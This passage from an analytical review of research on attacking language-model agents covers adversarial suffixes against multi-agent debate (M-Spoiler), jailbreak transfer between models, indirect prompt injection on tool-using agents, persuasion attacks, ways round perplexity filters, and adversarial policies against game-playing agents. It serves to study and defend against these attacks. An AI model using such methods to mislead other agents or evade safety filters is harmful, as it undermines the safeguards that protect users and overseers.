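For the remaining pair, Qwen2 with Llama 2, success rose from 57.6% to 62.2% when the attacker knew both models, a gain of about two requests in 48. The standard deviations over three runs were 5.5 and 4.1 points, so chance could easily produce a difference this size.

Liu and colleagues also tested four values of α to find the best weighting of the turns, and the results give another indication of the noise. The baseline doesn't simulate a debate, so α should not affect it, but its success rate against Qwen2 and Llama 2 still ranged from 21.5% to 29.9%. M-Spoiler's results differed little between α = 0.6 and equal weights (57.6% and 55.6% against this pair), so the evidence for favouring early turns is also weak.

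Improvements to the method had a larger effect than the second model did. The table shows how the success rate for an attacker who knows only Qwen2 changes as Liu and colleagues add parts of M-Spoiler to the baseline.

| Unknown partner | Baseline | Stubborn agent | Stubborn and critical agents | Both, with a third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
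| Vicuna | 6.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% | 17.7% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.9% | 20.1% | 47.9% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Against Llama 2, rehearsing with a stubborn copy of Qwen2 doubled the success rate without any new information about the partner. A third turn of rehearsal brought the rate to 63.9%, slightly above that of the attacker that knew both models but rehearsed for only two turns. The critical agent helped the attack against Llama 2 and Guanaco but hurt it against Vicuna.

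### Comparing attackers on the same pair

The full set of target agents and partners allows a comparison that holds the group fixed and changes only what the attacker knows. This comparison reinterprets published results from Liu and colleagues, who did not design their experiments for this purpose.

| Pair | Knows neither | Knows one | Knows the other | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Vicuna | 4.16% | 5.80% (Llama 3) | 63.19% (Vicuna) | Not reported |
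| Llama 3 and Guanaco | 6.25% | 6.37% (Llama 3) | 75.24% (Guanaco) | Not reported |
| Qwen2 and Llama 2 | Not reported | 11.80% (Llama 2) | 57.63% (Qwen2) | 62.24% |

In both pairs that included Llama 3, knowing only that model barely helped the attacker, who did about as well with a suffix built on Qwen2, a model outside the debate. Knowing Vicuna or Guanaco instead raised the success rate to between 63% and 75%. In the third pair, Llama 2 and Qwen2, an attacker who knew only Llama 2 gained 50 percentage points by learning about Qwen2, while one who knew only Qwen2 gained fewer than 5 by learning about Llama 2.

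The same asymmetry appears across most of the 15 possible pairs of different models. The attacker succeeds 55% of the time on average when it knows the more useful of the two agents, and 14% when it knows the less useful one. The gap exceeds 25 points in 11 pairs. Three of the four exceptions pair Vicuna with Qwen2, Mistral or Guanaco, where the attack rarely succeeds whichever agent the attacker knows. The fourth is Mistral with Guanaco.

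The pattern also does not depend on the details of M-Spoiler. Baseline suffixes succeeded against the pair of Llama 3 and Vicuna 44.2% of the time when built on Vicuna and 0.7% when built on Llama 3. M-Spoiler's untargeted success rates against the same pair, which count any departure from the correct verdict, were 69.6% when built on Vicuna and 11.5% when built on Llama 3.

Which agent the attacker knows therefore appears to matter more than how many it knows. A likely reason is that some models are easier to persuade than others. The attack on Llama 3 and Vicuna succeeds only if both call the request safe. If Llama 3 readily adopts its partner's view, an attacker who fools Vicuna also gets Llama 3's agreement. Fooling Llama 3 is much less useful if Vicuna keeps its own view and may persuade Llama 3 to change back. The attacker would then benefit more from knowing the agent that is harder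 to persuade, since the other will follow.

Results from suffixes built on a single model support this explanation. Suffixes built on Qwen2 succeeded 96.5% of the time against Qwen2 and Llama 3, but 4.2% of the time against Llama 3 and Vicuna. Llama 3 is in both pairs, so its vote seems to depend heavily on its companion. The companion's arguments also need not be good. Liu and colleagues showed 48 adversarial responses to ten people, who agreed with almost none of the responses to harmful requests.

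Separate evidence suggests that models differ in how readily they change their answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's responses, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 3.1% of disputes against one opponent and 0.6% against another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 28% to 41% of disputes.

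Llama 3.1 8B, a successor to the Llama 3 model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, had the highest rate, at 45%. This is only loosely consistent with the idea that Llama 3 gives in easily. Llama 3.1 8B also failed to reach agreement more often than the other models, partly because it kept changing its verdict without settling on its opponent's.

### Speaking order and the model used to build the suffix

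Changing which agent the attacker knows may also change which agent speaks first. In the example debates that Liu and colleagues print, the known agent's verdict comes first. If this holds in all their debates, the agent the attacker knows, whether Vicuna or Llama 3, always opens the debate.

Speaking order can have a large effect on which answer wins a debate. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one debate exam questions, speaking in turn over four rounds. On questions where the two models had disagreed when answering alone and the group chose one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which a judge chose between two sides. In a small set of 72 debates,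 judges picked the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

Other experiments found weaker effects of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* tried every speaking order for three agents. The first speaker influenced attitudes in the opening rounds, but attitudes tended to be the same by the closing remarks. *Synthetic Socratic Debates (2025)* found no significant effect of order on the agents' confidence or whether they reached consensus.

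If speaking first helped every model equally, that alone could not explain why knowing Vicuna is so much better than knowing Llama 3, because the known agent would have the advantage in both cases. The effect would have to differ between models, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found differences of this kind. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. GPT-4.1 tended to adopt a verdict it had just read, though it rarely changed one it had already given.

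A similar difference between Llama 3 and Vicuna could account for much of the 57-point gap. This would still be a difference in how easily each model yields, but a designer could reduce it by having the agents answer independently before reading each other's messages. Testing each suffix with the speaking order reversed would show how much of the gap comes from order.

The model used to build the suffix is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the known agent in all of these pairs runs that same model. Suffixes built on Vicuna might work better on other models than suffixes built on Llama 3 do. They would then succeed against the pair of Llama 3 and Vicuna partly by fooling Llama 3 directly, without Vicuna having to persuade it.

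Suffixes built on Llama 3 succeeded every time against a pair of Llama 3 agents, so they are not weak in general. Their failure elsewhere could mean that they do not transfer to other models, that Llama 3 cannot persuade its partners, or both.

If persuasion explains the gap, the attacker needs to know an influential agent in the group, but if transfer explains it, the attacker could use a good stand-in model and might not need to know any of the agents. Liu and colleagues used only suffixes built on Qwen2 in their zero-information tests. Testing suffixes built on Mistral against Llama 3 and Vicuna, for example, would help separate the two explanations, since Mistral was the most useful model to know on average.

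### What an attacker could do with both models

The small gain at full information probably understates what an attacker with access to both models can achieve, because M-Spoiler takes losses and gradients only from the target agent. At full information, Liu and colleagues keep Qwen2 as the target agent and use Llama 2 as the stubborn agent. The attacker can therefore simulate the debate with the partner's real model, but does not use that model's gradients to make the suffix work on the partner too.

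The attacker learns little about how Llama 2 normally behaves, even in rehearsal, because it instructs Llama 2 to be stubborn. An attacker with both agents' weights could let Llama 2 respond as it would in the real debate. It could also minimise the sum of both agents' losses. Liu and colleagues define this objective but do not use it, because their main attacker knows only one agent.

The results for single target agents give a rough minimum for a full-information attacker's success rate. Such an attacker can build one suffix on each agent, try both on its own copies of the pair, and use the better one. Across the 15 pairs of different models, this would succeed about 55% of the time, compared with 34% for an attacker who knows only one of the two agents, chosen at random. On this estimate, full information raises the success rate by at least 21 percentage points on average, mainly because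 it guarantees that the attacker knows the agent that is more useful for building a suffix.

The minimum is 97% for Mistral and Llama 3, so a better method could add almost nothing. It is only 19% for Qwen2 and Vicuna, so this pair would be a much better test of what an attacker gains from using both models' gradients. Liu and colleagues use Qwen2 and Vicuna to explain how their full-information attack works, but they report full-information results only for the two pairs in the table above.

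### Larger groups

Liu and colleagues tested how group size affects the attack by combining one Qwen2 agent, whose model the attacker knew, with up to 100 Llama 3 agents.

| Total agents | M-Spoiler | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.52% | 72.91% |
| 3 | 64.58% | 54.86% |
| 4 | 54.86% | 39.58% |
| 6 | 35.41% | 30.55% |
| 11 | 22.22% | 14.58% |
| 21 | 13.88% | 9.82% |
| 51 | 11.34% | 8.23% |
| 101 | 9.41% | 6.24% |

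Attack success falls most, by 32 points, when a second Llama 3 agent joins as the third agent. This gives the attacker another agent to persuade, and two agents must still call the request safe, since a pair has to agree and a group of three needs a majority. The two Llama 3 agents probably reinforce each other's view that the request is harmful, which would also explain why a model that is so easily persuaded in a pair is harder to persuade in a group.

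In a debate among 101 agents, one fooled agent is unlikely to persuade 50 others. Each agent reads a randomly selected response from its peers, so on average only one of the 100 Llama 3 agents reads the Qwen2 agent's response each round. Its influence would need many rounds to reach a majority. Some of the remaining successes may come from the suffix acting directly on Llama 3, in which case they are little evidence of how much the attacker gains from knowing Qwen2.

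The attack's success depends on which models are in the group as well as how many. In groups of three that included Qwen2, M-Spoiler succeeded 64.6% of the time when the other two were Llama 3 and Llama 2, 37.3% with Llama 3 and Guanaco, and 7.1% with Guanaco and Vicuna. The baseline did slightly better against the last group, at 10.4%. When all six models took part, M-Spoiler succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% against one Qwen2 and five Llama 3 agents.

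The trend reverses if the number of agents running the known model grows with the group. Liu and colleagues built suffixes on Llama 2 and tested them in groups where Llama 2 ran a third of the agents and the others included Llama 3 and Vicuna. M-Spoiler's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with 15, while the baseline's rose from 52.5% to 57.5%. They describe the attack as more infectious in the larger group.

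Majority voting could produce this increase even if influence spread no further. In a group of three, one Llama 2 agent needs one of the other two votes, or half, for a majority. In a group of 15, five Llama 2 agents need three of the other ten, or 30%.

Suppose that every Llama 2 agent calls the request safe and each of the others does so independently with probability q. The success rate with three agents is 1 − (1 − q)². Setting this to 57.5% gives q = 0.35, which makes the chance of at least three votes out of ten 73%, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation predicts 65% for the baseline, somewhat above the observed 57.5%. The calculation is too simple for a real debate, but it shows that the result is not strong evidence of infection.

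The share of agents that run a known model is therefore more informative for an attacker than the number of known models. If a developer uses one model for many agents, an attacker who knows that model can target a large block of votes. In the 15-agent group, the attacker knows one of the three models but can optimise directly against five agents.

### Other tasks and defences

Liu and colleagues compared the three levels of information only on the task of detecting harmful requests. The value of information could differ on other tasks, because some make a given partner much easier to mislead. With Vicuna as the partner, suffixes built on Qwen2 succeeded 7.6% of the time on harmful requests, but 87.5% of the time when the aim was to make the pair classify a positive film review as negative. If a general attack already succeeds that often, knowing the second model can improve it only slightly.

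High success rates can also include many mistakes that the models make without an attack. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2 and Llama 3 gave the answer the attacker wanted 75.8% of the time without an attack. M-Spoiler raised this to 97.9%, a gain of only 22 percentage points.

The software that runs the debate also affects the results. M-Spoiler succeeded 67.7% of the time against Qwen2 and Llama 3 in CAMEL AI, a framework for conversations between agents, compared with 96.5% in the standard debate. The attacker knew the same model in both cases.

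Liu and colleagues tested two defences. The first, introspection, has each agent check its own answer before the debate starts. It reduced M-Spoiler's success rate from 96.5% to 85.4% with Llama 3 as the partner and from 20.1% to 12.5% with Mistral, but barely changed it with Llama 2, Guanaco or a second Qwen2. With Vicuna, the rate rose from 7.6% to 15%. A target agent that the suffix has already fooled may confirm its mistake.

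The second defence is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. Liu and colleagues set the filter to reject anything above 350. The original AdvBench requests scored between about 6 and 320, while most requests with a GCG-style suffix scored above 6,000. The filter would so block most of the attacks used in the three-level comparison, however many models the attacker knew.

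An attacker can avoid the filter by changing the search method. AutoDAN produces fluent text, and M-Spoiler's prompts built with it scored between 12 and 270, so the filter could not distinguish them from ordinary requests. These prompts succeeded 93.8% of the time against Qwen2 and Llama 3 and 55.8% against Qwen2 and Llama 2, close to the rates with GCG. But AutoDAN alone did nearly as well, at 91.7% and 52.3%, and it did better than M-Spoiler's version when the partner was Vicuna or Mistral. Against a group with such a filter, an attacker who knows one model and is aware of the filter could do better than one who knows every model but is unaware of the filter.

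## Attacking agents the attacker knows nothing about

An attacker who knows none of the models in a group can query the agents and use their replies to improve its attack, or develop the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks on models that also process images or sound. Of the 65 works it compares in detail, 36 assume black-box access, which covers both approaches, and 16 assume white-box access. Because replies carry information about the victim, an attack is strictly zero-information only if the attacker sends it once, before seeing any replies.

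### How an attack transfers

The attacker works in three steps:

1. It chooses a stand-in model that it owns or can query freely.
2. It optimises the attack on the stand-in until it works there.
3. It sends the same text, unchanged, to the unknown victim.

The last step succeeds only if the victim shares the weakness that the attack exploits in the stand-in. Let S be the event that the attack works on the stand-in, and T the event that it works on the victim. Then:

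P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S)

If an attacker tests each attack on the stand-in and discards the failures, its success rate is P(T | S), the probability that an attack works on the target given that it worked on the stand-in. Some researchers report this rate, and others report P(T), the success rate across all attacks, which is usually lower.

An attack on a group may have to transfer to more than one agent. Suppose a suffix has a 30% chance of fooling each of two unknown agents, the attack must fool both, and neither agent influences the other. The attack succeeds 9% of the time if the two outcomes are independent, but 30% of the time if the agents have exactly the same weaknesses. Using different models therefore makes a group safer only to the extent that those models fail on different inputs.

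### Optimised suffixes since 2023

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that attacks made with the GCG search method transferred inconsistently among 13 models with published weights. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, had called their attacks "universal and transferable" in their paper's title. In the 2024 tests, models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even with suffixes optimised directly on them.

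The most detailed recent measurement concerns single agents that use tools. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied indirect prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In this kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent will read. The agents handled simulated email, banking, travel and team-messaging tasks. An attack counted as successful only if a direct software check showed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an unauthorised email.

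Hofer and colleagues used GCG to find 30 tokens to place around the planted instruction, 15 on each side. They optimised these strings on Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, and sent them unchanged to seven other models.

| Victim | String built for one task | String built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the stand-in) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
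| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

These rates come from 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal, chosen because the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least sometimes. Across all 80 pairs, GCG succeeded only 23% to 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, so transfer would probably be even rarer without this selection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, and the rates may not hold for those.

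Red-teaming competitions, in which many people try to break AI systems to expose their weaknesses, support the same conclusion. Hofer and colleagues cite a large one in which agents from every model family were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but attacks transferred poorly between open models and frontier models. An attack designed for one family therefore often fails against another.

A transferred attack can also fail because the victim resists even attacks built directly on it. In *AnchorRep*, a 2026 paper on defending against transferred attacks, GCG suffixes built on the victim made Mistral comply with a harmful request 77% of the time, but Llama 3 8B only 5% of the time. When full access to the weights yields only 5%, an attacker without any information about the model loses little. The goal also matters. In the debates described earlier, suffixes built on Llama 3 always made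 a pair of Llama 3 agents call such a request safe, which is easier than making a model comply with it.

### Why models share weaknesses

Researchers first tried to explain why attacks transfer between models by studying image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main theories. One attributes transfer to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients. Another is that different models learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help a model predict correctly but that an attacker can easily alter.

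For language models, the strongest evidence for shared features comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They collected 10,329 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) and tested them on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represents most similarly in its internal activations. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is:

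m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

A similarity of 1 means the models agree completely on which prompts are alike. Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model, averaged over ten responses, predicted whether it would succeed on the other. None of the 380 ordered pairs of models had both high similarity and poor prediction. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similarity appears to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

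They also changed the similarity experimentally through distillation, training a model from one family to imitate how a model from another family answered 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of three such pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, and so did new GCG suffixes built on the imitator. This is better evidence than a correlation, although comparing a model before and after training does not fully separate the effect of imitation from that of extra training. The method also requires thousands of replies from the victim, so an attacker who uses it no longer has zero information. But the preparation is hard to notice because the attacker never has to send the victim a harmful request during it.

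Ball and colleagues looked for the particular feature that suffixes exploit. They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference as its refusal direction, v. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. If a is the activation for a harmful request and a′ is the activation once the suffix is attached, the suffix's push is:

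Δ = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far an activation points towards refusal. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and found that most of the suffixes that transferred had a large push. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly were also easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

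Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, also worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. This is probably because a suffix strong enough to break the more resistant model is more than strong enough to break the other. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim might therefore do better by building suffixes on a resistant model than on an easy one. The zero-information suffixes in the debate experiments, which succeeded only 4% to 6% of the time, were all built on Qwen2.

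Shared ancestry would explain why Hofer and colleagues' strings worked within the Qwen family and mostly failed outside it. But ancestry is hard to separate from shared features, because models in a family tend to have similar training data and designs, and developers often distil the small ones from the large ones. Shared ancestry also doesn't guarantee transfer. *Snare* (2026) tests a defence that fine-tunes a model by adding a small set of new weights. Suffixes built on the original model worked well on that model but never on the defended version. Ancestry seems to help the attacker only if later training leaves the inherited weakness in place.

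An attack may also transfer because it relies on something that nearly all developers train their models to do. Xu, Hu and colleagues, in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, divide jailbreaks partly along these lines. Strategy-based attacks use social or rhetorical devices and depend on the general tendency of language models to be helpful and follow instructions. Flaw-based attacks depend on faults that vary between models, such as poor handling of particular languages. If this explanation is right, an attack can transfer from the stand-in to a victim with the same basic job, even if the two models have no common ancestor and are not otherwise especially similar.

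### Attacks written as ordinary argument

If that is right, persuasion should transfer better than strings of meaningless tokens, because any model that takes part in a discussion has to respond to arguments. Susceptibility to persuasion is common. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), even GPT-4o, the most resistant of nine models, fell from 56% to 27% accuracy on exam questions after three turns of misleading argument.

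Several researchers have trained a model to persuade one listener model and then tested it on others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained only against Llama 3.1 8B also became more persuasive to Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) tests newer listeners with a persuader trained against Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B accepted the persuader's case 52% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the persuader had never encountered, accepted it 75% and 45% of the time, respectively. Since the persuader did better on Luna than on the model it had trained against, differences in how easily the listeners are persuaded must have outweighed any loss from switching listeners.

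Bozdag and co-authors published another persuader in 2026. Ju and colleagues say that it learns by interacting directly with its target, and they place it among work on changing a single listener's answer. It reduced the accuracy of Ju and colleagues' debating agents to 43%, while their own insider, which plans with a model of the other agents, reduced it to 25%. A persuader that learns from its target's replies has query access, so its success against that target is not evidence of what an attacker with no information can do.

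How easily a model is persuaded varies with the model, the subject and the persuader. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-4o over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated effect of 0.57 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scenario and exactly zero, meaning no influence, in another. Gemma 4 31B yielded more to Gemini 3.1 (0.49) than to Grok 4.20 (0.10) in the same scenario. A persuasive attack can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what the attacker knows about the victim's model.

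*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest cross-model success rates. The victim is a single fact-checking model, and the attacker generates the attack by running a debate between two agents. One agent argues for the true verdict on a claim and the other for the false one. Over four phases, each agent chooses whether to appeal to logic, emotion or authority, and adjusts its choices according to how well they work. The attacker then gives the victim the closing statement for the false verdict as evidence about the claim.

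Huang and colleagues varied both the model that wrote the attack and the victim. Against four of their five defences, the attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time for every combination of the two. The fifth, known-answer detection, looks for responses that conflict with a reference answer. The table shows the attack's success rate against this defence.

| Model writing the attack | Victim: Gemma 2 9B | Victim: Llama 3.1 8B | Victim: Llama 3 8B |
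|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 86.8% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 94.3% |

The attack success rate varies by up to 10 points depending on which model writes the attack, but by about 2 points at most across victims. Llama 3 does no better against another copy of itself than against Gemma 2. In this setting, the writer's skill matters more than any match between writer and victim.

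However, this setting is easy for the attacker. The victim sees the false argument and no rebuttal, which almost guarantees that a fact-checker that trusts the evidence it receives will be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested four small models without defences, and another attack, AutoDAN, also succeeded every time against all of them. In a further test with Qwen3-32B in every role, they estimate that the victim would have given the wrong verdict in 23.5% of trials even without an attack. Excluding these trials left the success rate at 99%, so errors the victim would have made anyway don't explain the result. But with success rates this high, knowing the victim could add little.

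### Sending an attack once and revising it

Huang and colleagues' attacker also has more information than a strict zero-information attacker, because when a passage fails, the debating agent sees the victim's verdict and can rewrite the passage. In a separate test on 210 claims, the attack succeeded on 104 (50%) in the first round and on 168 (80%) within ten rounds. Even the first-round figure may overstate how often a single message succeeds, because each round allows one rewrite.

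An attacker who sends one message and sees nothing of the target can't tailor the message to it. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) defines a "blind attacker" who picks one of 23 persuasion techniques at random. Such an attacker can usually do better by choosing the technique that works best on average across many models.

Most published attacks rely on feedback from the victim. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' comparison of 34 jailbreaks, only ten work without any response from it. The attacker in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) remembers every earlier attempt, but the victim starts afresh each time. Each message therefore has to persuade on its own, and earlier attempts can't make the victim suspicious.

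Hofer and colleagues tested TAP, a search method that relies on feedback rather than access to the victim's weights. One model writes several candidate injections, the victim responds to each, a judge model scores the responses, and the first model revises the best candidates for up to five rounds. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for GCG, which has full access to the weights.

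The comparison suggests that GCG makes poor use of the model's weights. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradients with random choices of tokens to try, success on two groups of tasks rose from about 25% to about 33%, so the gradients added nothing. The attacker still used the model's output probabilities to choose among candidates. The comparison does not prove that replies are more useful than weights, since an attacker who has the weights can also run TAP.

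The ability of the model writing the injections had a much larger effect than access to the victim's model. For injections meant to work on many tasks, TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B 10.7% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 45.2% when GPT-5 did.

### When knowledge of the victim matters most

These results suggest that knowing the victim may help most with attacks that exploit one model's quirks, and least with attacks that exploit behaviours common to most models. Two research groups attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with methods developed on Qwen models, which allows a rough test. Hofer and colleagues' optimised strings succeeded at most 7.7% of the time. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to jailbreak another agent through conversation. It succeeded 67% of the time against Qwen2.5 32B, the agent it was developed on, and 56% against Gemini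 2.5 Flash without further training. It also succeeded 39% of the time against an open model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist such attacks.

The tasks differed, so the type of attack cannot explain the whole gap between 8% and 56%, but the direction of the gap supports the hypothesis. The learned attacks were short, instruction-like phrases rather than sustained persuasion, so an attack can transfer without being a good argument. It may only need to resemble something most models have learned to obey.

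Other evidence complicates the division between quirks and habits. Ball and colleagues trace the transfer of suffixes, which look like pure quirks, to refusal, a behaviour that developers train into nearly every model. Readable attacks can also be specific to one model. The injections that TAP found for Qwen3-4B mostly claimed authority or ordered the agent to drop its task, an approach that largely failed on GPT-5. The ones that worked on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's existing task. The division is also unclear for game-playing agents, since a strategy learned against one Go program can sometimes beat others.

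Knowledge of the victim can also help an attacker choose among general attacks. Angell and colleagues' distilled models were better than the originals at identifying which ready-made jailbreaks would work on the victim. Nobody had optimised those jailbreaks for either model, so the benefit came from choosing better among them. An attacker benefits in a similar way when a signal reveals the victim's type and helps it choose between specialised attacks.

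A proper test would compare attacks built on a stand-in model with the same kind of attacks built on the victim, for both suffixes and persuasion. The persuader studies don't allow this comparison, because nobody trained those persuaders directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 4.5. Hofer and colleagues provide an approximate comparison for GPT-5. Transferred strings succeeded less than 1% of the time, while TAP, which was revised using GPT-5's replies, succeeded 4.7% of the time. Feedback thus added about 4 percentage points per attempt. With four independent attempts, however, TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, so a small advantage per attempt can still matter to an attacker who can keep trying.

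## Learning an attack by playing against the victim

An attacker that can repeatedly play a game against a victim can train its own agent to beat that victim. The agent learns an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing that makes that particular victim play badly. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but training takes thousands or millions of games.

### How the training works

The method depends on the victim staying the same while the attacker learns. If both learned at once, each would face an opponent that kept changing. When the victim is frozen, its behaviour becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment.

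Gleave and colleagues make this precise by folding the victim into the game's transition function. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′ when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s. If the victim's policy is π_v, the attacker faces a one-player problem with this transition function:

T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The attacker can't calculate T_α, because it doesn't know π_v, but each move it plays against the victim gives it a sample. It uses these samples in a loop:

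1. The attacker's agent plays a batch of games against the frozen victim.
2. It receives a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss or draw.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to better results more likely.
4. The updated agent plays the next batch.

The algorithm computes gradients only for the attacker's own network, so it doesn't need the victim's weights. Learning is slow because a loss doesn't show which moves in a long game were mistakes. The trained attacker approximates a best response to the victim, so its results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

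### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked robot-control agents that another group had trained through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. They trained their attackers for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and across a finish line. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, although it never stood up and instead collapsed into a contorted position on the ground. Adversarial goalkeepers in a penalty shootout also stayed on the ground.

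The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. But the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attack works through what the victim sees by hiding the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant value typical of the start of a game and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won.

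| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner made the runner perform worse, but hiding the adversarial blocker made it almost unbeatable. This attacker therefore wins by changing what the runner observes and hardly obstructs it physically. Strange behaviour alone is not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games against a runner that could see them. In the penalty shootout, however, such opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some of the attacker's success there required no learning.

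The attack took more play than the 3% figure suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim from different random starting points and reported the best one in their summary of win rates. Together, the five used 100 million time steps, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training. They also chose their training settings by hand and by trying 100 random combinations. An attacker with a limited number of games would have to use some of them on unsuccessful attempts too.

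Some victims take much more play to beat. Czempin and Gleave attacked agents that had trained for 25 million time steps in Laser Tag, a simple grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam. The attackers needed almost 15 million steps on average to start outscoring their victims, about 60% of the victims' own training, and some victims were never outscored during the experiment. In a second game, Simple Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark that only its opponent can identify. The attack failed until the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 tokens at each step. The tokens had no direct effect on movement, but they gave the attacker more ways to alter what the victim observed.

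Gleave and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their robots. Humanoid victims were easier to exploit than four-legged ones, which had fewer joints to observe. If this holds more widely, agents that exchange free text should be especially vulnerable to attack, since a sentence offers far more choices than 50 tokens.

An attacker can beat most of these victims with enough play, so Czempin and Gleave measure a defence by how much play the attacker needs. They trained Laser Tag agents against populations of 20 to 80 opponents instead of against one copy of themselves. Attackers then took longer to find a winning strategy, and larger populations generally delayed them more, though the results were noisy. The defence takes a lot of compute because every opponent in the population trains for as long as the protected agent.

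### Superhuman Go programs

The robot victims played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking KataGo. Their attacker had more access than the robot attackers because it could run KataGo's network on any position.

The attacker also benefits from KataGo's published training history. An untrained attacker that played only the strongest version would lose every game and learn little. The attacker therefore starts against an early, weak version and moves on to a stronger one once it wins more than half of its games. When it reaches the latest version, it faces that version with increasing amounts of search. An attacker with access only to the finished program would lack most of these easier opponents.

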